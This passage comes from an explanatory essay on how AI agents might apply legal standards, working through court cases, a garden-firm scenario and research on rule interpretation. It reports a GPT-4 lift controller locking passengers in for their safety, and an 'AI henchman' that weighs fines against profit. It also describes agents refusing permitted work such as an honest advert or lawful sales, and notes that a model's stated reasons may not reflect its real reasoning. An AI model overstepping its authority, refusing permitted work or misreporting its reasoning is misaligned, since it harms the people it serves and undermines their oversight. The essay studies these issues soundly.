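After the survey, a court still has to choose how to treat doubtful wording. Suppose 55 percent of speakers would call the trampoline job landscaping. American courts usually read doubtful wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, so the garden firm would probably be covered. If a town had made unlicensed landscaping a crime, the same 55 percent would be a poor reason to convict anyone, because courts tend to read doubtful criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Both principles rest on views about who should lose out when language is unclear, not on how people use the word.

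Pruss and Allen's final objection is that a judge who let a model decide a case would lack legitimacy, because the judge would be abandoning the job of judging even if the model reproduced public opinion perfectly. They expect judges to ask models about the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" and treat the answers as flawed evidence, but insist that no model should ever decide whether a parent who brought a baby stroller into the park broke the rule. That advice makes sense only if people can separate what "vehicle" means from whether the parent broke the rule.

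### Standards that become numbers

Evaluative standards can also leave less to judgment than their wording suggests. For some goods, "a reasonable time" is a fixed number of hours. Under US Department of Agriculture regulations, a buyer who wants to reject a truckload of fresh vegetables has eight hours to do so once it knows the load has arrived and can inspect it, or 24 hours for a rail shipment. A wholesaler's agent therefore only has to check the time. The regulation doesn't cover turf, so the garden agent still has to judge what is reasonable.

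Courts set such numbers too. The Constitution bans unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court has read that ban to require that anyone arrested without a warrant get a prompt hearing before a judge or magistrate on whether the police had good grounds. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Court decided that a hearing within 48 hours is generally prompt enough. Nobody could have worked out that number from the meanings of the words alone. Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, would have set the limit at 24 hours.

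The number made value judgment necessary less often, but some unusual cases still require it. A delay of thirty hours can still be unreasonable if the police used the time to look for evidence that would justify the arrest, and a delay of sixty hours can be lawful in a real emergency. An agent that knew only the number would get both cases wrong.

### Disputes about the kind of question

Courts sometimes disagree about whether to interpret a phrase with a dictionary or by judgment. Flanagan and colleagues describe the case of Roderick Jones, an Australian who wanted Irish citizenship. The statute required a year's "continuous residence" immediately before the application. In 2019 Ireland's High Court consulted the *Oxford English Dictionary* and read this as "unbroken", so that even a day trip abroad would have disqualified an applicant. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading as "overly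 literal" and preferred a reasonable and pragmatic one, which allowed up to six weeks of travel. In 2023 the Irish parliament amended the statute to allow 70 days abroad, and up to 30 more in exceptional circumstances.

The dispute in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) was about whether a tariff law used the botanical or the everyday meaning of its words. The Tariff Act of 1883 taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. The Nix family's firm had paid duty on tomatoes from the West Indies and sued the customs collector in New York to get it back, because botanists classify the tomato as a fruit. The Supreme Court agreed about the botany but ruled against the firm. It said that tomatoes are vegetables in everyday speech, since people eat them with the main part of dinner and not for dessert.

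Both sides could agree on every fact about tomatoes and on how botanists and cooks talk. More evidence of usage would not have settled which vocabulary the Court should follow. The Court relied on a legal presumption that words in a tariff have their ordinary meaning unless the trade uses them in a special sense. Two witnesses from the produce business had testified that the trade did not. The question was not evaluative either, because the choice did not depend on whether tomatoes are good or bad.

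The word in *Nix* might have been technical but turned out to be ordinary, whereas "knowingly", in the District of Columbia's law on cruelty to animals, looks ordinary but has a technical meaning. *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, 2025) explains that the local courts read it as "general intent with malice". To establish malice in this sense, the prosecution has to prove that the owner had no justification or excuse and was at least aware of a "plain and strong likelihood" of harm, rather than that the owner acted out of spite. A model that accurately reported how people use "knowingly" would state the wrong test, and looking up "malice" in a dictionary would produce another wrong one.

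### A dog in a hot car

Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car in Washington for about an hour and twenty minutes in September 2023. It was 98 degrees Fahrenheit outside, and she had left all four windows open a few inches. A passer-by called for help, and firefighters got the dog out before Ross returned. A trial judge convicted her of cruelty to animals. In February 2025 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the conviction by two votes to one, and judges on both sides said they had asked ChatGPT questions.

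The statute applies to anyone in charge of an animal who "unnecessarily fails to provide" it with such things as proper food, shelter or protection from the weather. Whether a dog is an "animal" is an easy question of usage, and whether the car was hot enough to make Cinnamon suffer is a question of fact. Whether her protection was "proper", and whether Ross failed "unnecessarily" to provide it, are partly questions of value, because they depend on how much care an owner owes a dog and what counts as a good enough excuse.

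The judges' disagreement was almost entirely about the facts. The government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in such a car. Judge Shanker, for the majority, replied that common sense can help a court draw conclusions from evidence but cannot replace the evidence. Nobody had measured the temperature in the car, which seemed to be in the shade, and an animal control officer thought Cinnamon "looked fine". Judge Deahl, dissenting, thought the car had very little shade and relied on the officer's testimony that a longer stay could have been fatal.

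To check his sense of what is common knowledge, Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes in 98-degree heat with the windows down a few inches. The answer was an unqualified yes. He then asked whether it is harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees, roughly the facts of a 1970 case in which the court had reversed a conviction. ChatGPT answered that it depends.

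The majority responded by asking ChatGPT what a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid without significant dents would have been worth in 2012. ChatGPT estimated $3,000 to $5,000. In an earlier case, the court had held that similar evidence did not allow jurors to conclude beyond a reasonable doubt that such a car was worth even $1,000. Shanker therefore reasoned that a confident answer from ChatGPT did not show that the evidence was sufficient. Deahl repeated the query with the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" added and got a more cautious reply.

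These queries concerned heat, dogs and used cars, not the meaning of a word or whether Ross had been cruel. *Ross* therefore differs from *Snell*, where Judge Newsom asked about ordinary meaning. Deahl also conceded that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good guide to common knowledge, since it can name the forty-first element in the periodic table.

One of his queries included the legal test as well as the facts. He asked whether ChatGPT could say, beyond a reasonable doubt, that leaving a dog in those conditions would create a plain and strong likelihood of harm, and it said yes. This is close to the use that Pruss and Allen rule out. Judge Howard, who wrote separately about courts and AI, did not think either of his colleagues had delegated the decision to AI.

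Courts in other states had upheld convictions after forty minutes at 84 degrees and after thirty minutes to an hour at about 92. Ross would have been well past a threshold based on those cases, but the majority distinguished them because those dogs had shown symptoms of overheating.

The kind of case also matters. The D.C. Circuit (2025) explains that a claimant in a negligence case under District of Columbia law needs no expert witness if the carelessness is within "common knowledge and everyday experience". A kennel that left a customer's dog in a hot car might therefore have to pay damages on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction.

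A more extreme case would have needed no argument about temperatures. Deahl imagined an owner who deliberately breaks each of a dog's legs with a baseball bat. He was making a point about proof of harm, but the example also shows how much the meaning of a thick term such as "cruel" can settle by itself. Someone who knew those facts and saw nothing cruel in them would seem not to understand the word. The facts do have to include the lack of a good reason, because a vet who rebreaks a badly healed leg to set it properly may cause as much pain, and nobody would call that cruel.

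### Telling the parts of a question apart

*Ross* shows why it is a mistake to label a whole statute, or even a whole legal term, as a matter of words or of values. The distinction applies to the components of a question. "Landscaping" is mostly a matter of usage, but someone still has to choose the context and decide how many speakers are enough. "A reasonable time" is mostly a matter of evaluation, though not for a truckload of lettuce, which spoils quickly. The two adjectives in "unfair or deceptive" also have components of several kinds.

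To find the components, it helps to ask whether two people could still disagree about whether the law applies if they knew every fact of the case and agreed about how speakers use the word. Two people who agree that a working truck is a vehicle can still disagree about the memorial for reasons other than usage, and the reasons they give will show what the disagreement is about. A grower who defends a nineteen-day delivery by pointing to a wet spring is evaluating the delivery. An importer who appeals to botany is arguing about whose usage the law adopts. If neither person has a reason to offer, the word is merely vague, like "night".

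Another test is how each of them should react to learning that 90 percent of speakers disagree. Someone who called the trampoline job "landscaping" should change their mind, at least about the word's ordinary meaning. The grower doesn't have to, since most of those speakers know little about turf.

Trying to replace the word with a list of facts can also help. A legislature could replace "animal" with a list of species without deciding how anyone ought to behave, but the Department of Agriculture could replace "a reasonable time" with eight hours only after judging how quickly a buyer ought to act. When writing the list takes that kind of judgment, the original word was evaluative, even though the people who apply the list no longer have to evaluate anything.

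These tests do not detect terms of art. Two dog owners in Washington could agree on all the facts and on how everybody uses "knowingly", and so have nothing left to argue about. Both could still be wrong about the law because neither had looked up how the courts there interpret the word.

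## How an agent should sort and answer legal questions

An agent should look for a legal definition of a word before it considers the word's ordinary meaning or whether anyone behaved well, because even a common word such as "knowingly" can have its own legal meaning.

### A procedure in five steps

The following procedure is a reconstruction from those arguments, not a published algorithm, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

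1. Find the governing text, and check whether a definition, a fixed number or a line of court decisions has already given the key word a legal sense.
2. Split what is left into components, by asking what two people could still disagree about if they knew every fact and agreed about usage.
3. Answer each component with its own kind of evidence. For word meaning, this is evidence of how people use the word. For facts, it is evidence of what happened. For an evaluation, it is doctrine, together with the reasons for and against.
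4. State how uncertain each answer is.
5. Act, choose a safer option, or consult a person.

Sometimes the first step is enough, as with the eight-hour limit for rejecting vegetables. But the agent has to know whose law to search. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the places where the system operates, where its developer or user is located, and where the people it affects are located. A member's home address can change the answer for the garden firm's cancellation page.

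The agent should record its uncertainty about each component separately, because each kind of doubt calls for a different response. If it doubts a fact, it can investigate. If it doubts how people use a word, it can look for a survey, or for the principle courts use to resolve doubtful wording. If it doubts what is fair, more data may not help.

Separate estimates also help the agent calculate how likely a practice is to meet every part of a legal test. A practice is unfair under the FTC's test only if it meets three conditions. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure that the cancellation page causes substantial injury, 80 percent sure that members could not reasonably avoid it, and 90 percent sure that no benefits outweigh it. If the conditions are independent, the chance that the page is unfair is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68 percent, which is lower than any of the three estimates.

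At the last step, a law-following agent should consider how likely the act is to be illegal and how much harm it would do, whether or not anyone would find out. An AI henchman would instead compare the profit with the likely fine. O'Keefe and colleagues accept some legal risk because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply, but they don't specify how much. On when to consult someone, Kolt and colleagues point to agency law, which sometimes requires a human agent to ask the principal for clarification.

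### The garden firm's four questions

Suppose the firm's insurance policy and application form do not mention play equipment, no court in the state has interpreted "landscaping", and the agent's model estimates that 60 percent of speakers would use the word for installing a sunken trampoline. Courts usually read ambiguous policies against the insurer, so the job is probably covered. But that principle helps only after someone has been hurt and the insurer has refused to pay, and the firm has promised its customers that insurance covers all its work. The agent should email the insurer and accept the job once the insurer confirms coverage in writing.

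The late turf involves two decisions that need different levels of confidence. The agent can tell the supplier today that the delivery seemed late. Prompt notice protects the firm's remedy if nineteen days was too long, and does almost no harm if it wasn't. Withholding part of the payment is riskier, because the firm would itself be breaking the contract if the turf came in time. Before withholding anything, the agent needs evidence of the trade's usual practice and of this supplier's past deliveries. If the two conflict, the owner should decide.

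The price list raises a factual question (whether the decimal point is a mistake) and an evaluative one (whether profiting from the mistake would be bad faith). Asking the supplier to confirm the price deals with both.

New York City's rule almost certainly settles the question of the cancellation page for members there. For other members, the agent estimates a 68 percent chance that the page is unfair and is also unsure whether it is "simple" enough. A one-screen page would remove nearly all of this risk but cost the firm revenue, so the agent should propose it to the owner and explain why. If the owner wants to keep the five screens, they should ask a lawyer before the agent continues running the page.

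In all four cases the agent can take a sensible next step without settling the hardest part of the question. This is partly luck, since an easy and safe option was available each time.

### Predicting a court or judging the merits

Suppose instead that a foreman tells the agent at dusk that the temporary fencing hasn't arrived, and asks whether the crew may go home and leave a half-dug pond open until morning. The agent has a few minutes to decide whether that would be reasonable care. It could try to predict how a court would rule if a child fell in, or it could itself weigh the danger against the burden of guarding against it, as the law expects the foreman to do.

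Holmes gave the best-known defence of prediction in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He advised anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" does, who cares only about the material consequences that knowing the law lets him predict. He described a legal duty as nothing more than a prediction that a court will make people suffer if they do certain things.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the AI henchman to this bad man, at least on one reading of Holmes. Their alternative model is what Hart called the internal point of view, the attitude of people who use legal rules to guide and evaluate conduct, whether or not they think the rules are morally legitimate. Scholars dispute whether an AI system can have this attitude, but developers can design a system to act like a person who has it.

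An agent can predict courts without becoming a bad man if it predicts how a court would rule on a case, rather than how likely the firm is to be sued and lose. Suppose there is a 68 percent chance that a court would find a small garden firm's cancellation page unfair, and a 1 percent chance that anyone will ever sue the firm over it. The bad man multiplies the two, gets less than 1 percent, and keeps the page, while a law-following agent uses only the 68 percent.

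O'Keefe and colleagues would also bar the agent from basing its prediction on the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence, committing perjury or obtaining a pardon, since none of these affects whether the conduct is legal. Federal judges already work under a similar restriction. When a case depends on state law that the state's courts have not settled, they make an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. It would be improper for them to base that guess on knowing that the justice with the deciding vote takes bribes.

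Prediction is attractive because it ties the agent to people who have authority to interpret the law. An agent can also use the prediction theory to handle doubt, even if Holmes was wrong about what law is. But O'Keefe and colleagues point out that some legal rules, especially those that bind the executive branch, hardly ever come before a court. Small private disputes also rarely reach court, because few people will go to trial over a thirty-dollar charge.

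When there is little precedent, prediction loses most of its advantage. If no court in the state has considered an open garden pit at night, the judge and jury will have to ask what care was reasonable, and the agent can hardly predict their answer without thinking about the same question. Prediction then adds mostly guesswork about who will be on the jury. Relying on prediction can also lead the agent into bad habits. Because a written cost-benefit analysis can anger a jury, an agent that aimed only at a good verdict might stop writing one, even though that would not make the pit any safer.

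O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent that judges the merits for itself might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and, by acting on them, threaten the stability of the legal order. This is more likely where precedent is thin, because few past decisions constrain the agent. Because the agent works for the firm, it may also find good-sounding reasons for the answer that lets the crew go home. O'Keefe and colleagues say some way is needed to tell an honest effort to interpret the law from a rationalisation, but they do not supply one.

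It therefore makes sense to use each method to check the other. The agent should follow court decisions where there are many. Where there are few, it should decide what a careful foreman ought to do, then ask whether a court could accept its reasons. If it concludes that someone should stay with the pit but expects a jury to excuse the firm for leaving, it should still have someone stay, because the firm has a duty to take care. If it concludes that the crew may leave but expects most juries to disagree, it has probably overlooked something and should look for a further precaution, such as laying boards across the hole.

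This amounts to following the stricter answer, which would be too expensive as a general policy. If an agent treated every late delivery as seriously as an open pit, the firm would spend more on precautions than it saved on lawsuits. Following the stricter answer makes sense when the possible harm is grave or the extra precaution costs little.

### Rules that models interpret alike

Researchers have built or tested a few parts of such a procedure. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied whether telling a model how to interpret a rule makes its verdicts more consistent with those of other models. Its opening example shows why this matters. The researchers gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.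 When GPT-4 learned of an epidemic lockdown, it shut two passengers in the lift for their own safety.

They took 56 rules from the principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its model Claude. These are broad instructions, such as respecting everyone's privacy, and not statutes. Five openly available models then acted as judges. Each read real conversations between people and a chatbot and decided whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

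D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of judges who gave the verdict y. If all five judges agree, D is 0. If they split four to one, it is about 0.72, and if they split three to two, about 0.97. An even split between two verdicts gives 1, the maximum.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of a first set of 1,000 conversations. For two of those rules, one about universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the judges disagreed in over 85 percent of conversations.

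He and colleagues then had the same judges apply the five most disputed rules to 5,000 conversations, once with no guidance and once with each of twelve interpretive methods. Most of the methods were adapted from the canons that courts use to read statutes. A "narrow" method resembled textualism, for example, and a "broad" one resembled purposivism. For all five rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they had no guidance. Many of the methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

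Rewording a rule worked better. In a separate experiment, one model applied all twelve methods, while another rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement among the methods. Replacing "respect" with "not infringe upon" in a rule about everyone's privacy and several other interests lowered the average entropy from 0.345 to 0.096. Replacing "minimize overall threats to humanity" with "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered it from 0.413 to 0.033. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

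These measure agreement, not correctness, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may not match what its author intended. Suppose a user asks for a lemon cake recipe. Giving the recipe does nothing to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks", so every judge might agree that the reply breaks the revised rule, even though nobody could have wanted the rule to forbid it.

An agent that reads a statute cannot reword it. It can only choose a method of interpretation, and a method that makes models agree may still be the wrong one. Five models that all read the tyre law narrowly would have agreed that Lawrence Burr's chicken coop was not a vehicle, but the appeal court held that it was.

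### Checking the structure of an argument

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes separating calculation from judgment. A language model translates legal texts into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. A verifier, which is a small, separate program, then checks the translation by fixed rules, and if it finds an error, the model tries again. During training, the result of the check also determines the model's reward. A translation earns full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests, partial credit if it is well formed but fails the tests, and nothing if it is malformed.

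This suits rules that can be applied by calculation. Under German law, a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that day falls on a weekend or holiday. A verifier can prove that a program for calculating such deadlines never returns a date earlier than the event.

Heydari and Leowald claim much less for open-textured questions. One of their examples is the test for whether Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce. They list five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature", and the language model must mark each one as supporting, opposing or neutral and give a written reason. The verifier can check that no factor is missing and that the conclusion fits the marks, but not whether the activity really is economic. Similarly, it could check that the garden agent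 had considered injury, avoidability and benefits, but not whether five screens are too many.

A verifier also cannot guarantee that the formal version states the law correctly, a problem the paper calls the specification gap. The paper's own example seems to illustrate this. It says the analysis should have ended before reaching the five factors if the statute contains an express link to movement between states and that link supports the statute. Yet in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court discussed such a link as part of that inquiry. A verifier that enforced the paper's version might reject an analysis that followed the Court.

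Heydari and Leowald have not compared their design with other systems, so it remains a proposal. They expect it to apply more widely as courts decide more cases, and explain why using the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a "vehicle" under a park ban because its danger to pedestrians matters more than the fun of riding it. A later court must then count an equally dangerous motor scooter as a vehicle too. An ambulance involves a reason that the first court never weighed, so a court can decide either way, and its decision will bind later courts.

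This describes well how judges fill in a standard, but it fits some standards better than others. Juries do not bind one another, so even a thousand verdicts about open pits may not make "reasonable care" any more definite. Judges can also reopen a question, as the Supreme Court did with Holmes's rule about railway crossings.

In both studies, someone has already picked out the rule, but an agent at work must first notice that a legal question has come up. In their survey and research agenda for legal alignment, Kolt and colleagues observe that most existing tests measure how well models perform legal tasks, while few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing something else, such as writing an advertisement. They propose testing whether agents ask if their planned actions are legal and whether they can pick out the legally relevant facts. An agent that could explain good faith perfectly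 would still fail the garden firm if it ordered the paving without considering whether the price raised a legal question.

### Would it be simpler to align AI with values?

If an agent needs value judgment to apply "fair" or "reasonable", its developers may seem to gain nothing by making it follow the law instead of building good values into it directly. Value alignment aims to build in those values, and developers do this by placing ethical limits on a system that its users cannot override.

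Lawfare lists four advantages of law over such values. Democratic institutions make it, a few recognised sources contain it, it is more precise than morality, and courts can settle disputes about it. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the first with Google's Gemini, whose image generator in early 2024 portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Many critics concluded that Google's employees had built their own politics into the product.

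Evaluative standards weaken some of these advantages. "Act in good faith" is no more precise than most moral maxims. A legislature has democratic authority to put the word "fair" in a law, but it is less clear that this authority extends to the meaning a language model gives the word. The model could therefore apply its developer's values to the firm's customers as if they were law.

Legal doctrine limits how much an agent can rely on its own value judgments. The FTC's test for unfairness requires substantial injury, so an agent that applies it cannot call a web page unfair just because it finds the page vulgar. The law also leaves people free to do many things that others disapprove of. A value-aligned agent might refuse to sell artificial grass because it is bad for insects, while an agent that only followed the law would sell it unless a law forbade the sale.

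When legal doctrine doesn't settle a question, people can still challenge the agent's judgment in court, whereas no comparable body hears appeals against a chatbot's ethical judgments. If the supplier thinks the agent was wrong to call the turf late, a court can decide the dispute, and the agent can learn from the ruling.

Court review is much less effective against excessive caution. If the agent wrongly decides that an honest advertisement is deceptive and refuses to publish it, probably no one will sue. The owner can correct the mistake only if the agent reports what it refused to do and why. Kolt and colleagues note that the law often requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, and suggest asking the same of AI systems. They also warn that a model's stated reasoning often doesn't reflect what produced its answer. The owner should therefore check whether the reasons are sound,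 and not assume that they explain the refusal.

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks following the law avoids value judgment, but O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim this. They accept that a law-following agent must at least reason about what people consider ethical to understand the law, and they do not rule out the agent doing its own moral reasoning. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "critical lower bound" that other kinds of alignment can complement.

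### One model making judgments for many firms

Another objection is that a machine has no authority to make the value judgment. When lawmakers require "reasonable care", they leave the decision to judges and to juries drawn from the community, not to a product that one company has copied thousands of times.

As for authority, everyone subject to a standard has to apply it before any court does. The foreman at dusk has to decide without a jury. If the agent takes over his job, it also has to apply the standard, and its decision binds a court no more than his would.

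The answer would not work for a machine that decided other people's disputes. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a textbook by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that the legal system would still need human decision-makers even if AI systems had to follow the law. In his view, interpretation is legitimate only if it comes from someone who is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism.

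A more serious difficulty is that a model repeats the same mistake for every firm that uses it, whereas human foremen make different ones. If every firm's agent decides that a tarpaulin is enough to make a pit safe, tarpaulins become the custom of the trade, which counts as evidence in the firms' favour. Under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could still reject the custom, but might not realise that the custom came from a single model.

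Copies of an AI agent are easier to correct than human foremen, because one ruling can reach all of them at once. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that if a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, that judge's mistakes and personal legal philosophy would spread just as fast. They suggest that panels of federal trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear disputes about the law governing these agents first. Congress already assigns certain election cases to three-judge panels.

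Such panels would do little for the garden firm, because state courts hear most disputes over turf and open pits. The firm can do more by giving its agent local evidence. Two agents running on the same model should reach different conclusions about a nineteen-day delivery if one firm's growers usually deliver in a week and the other's usually deliver in three.
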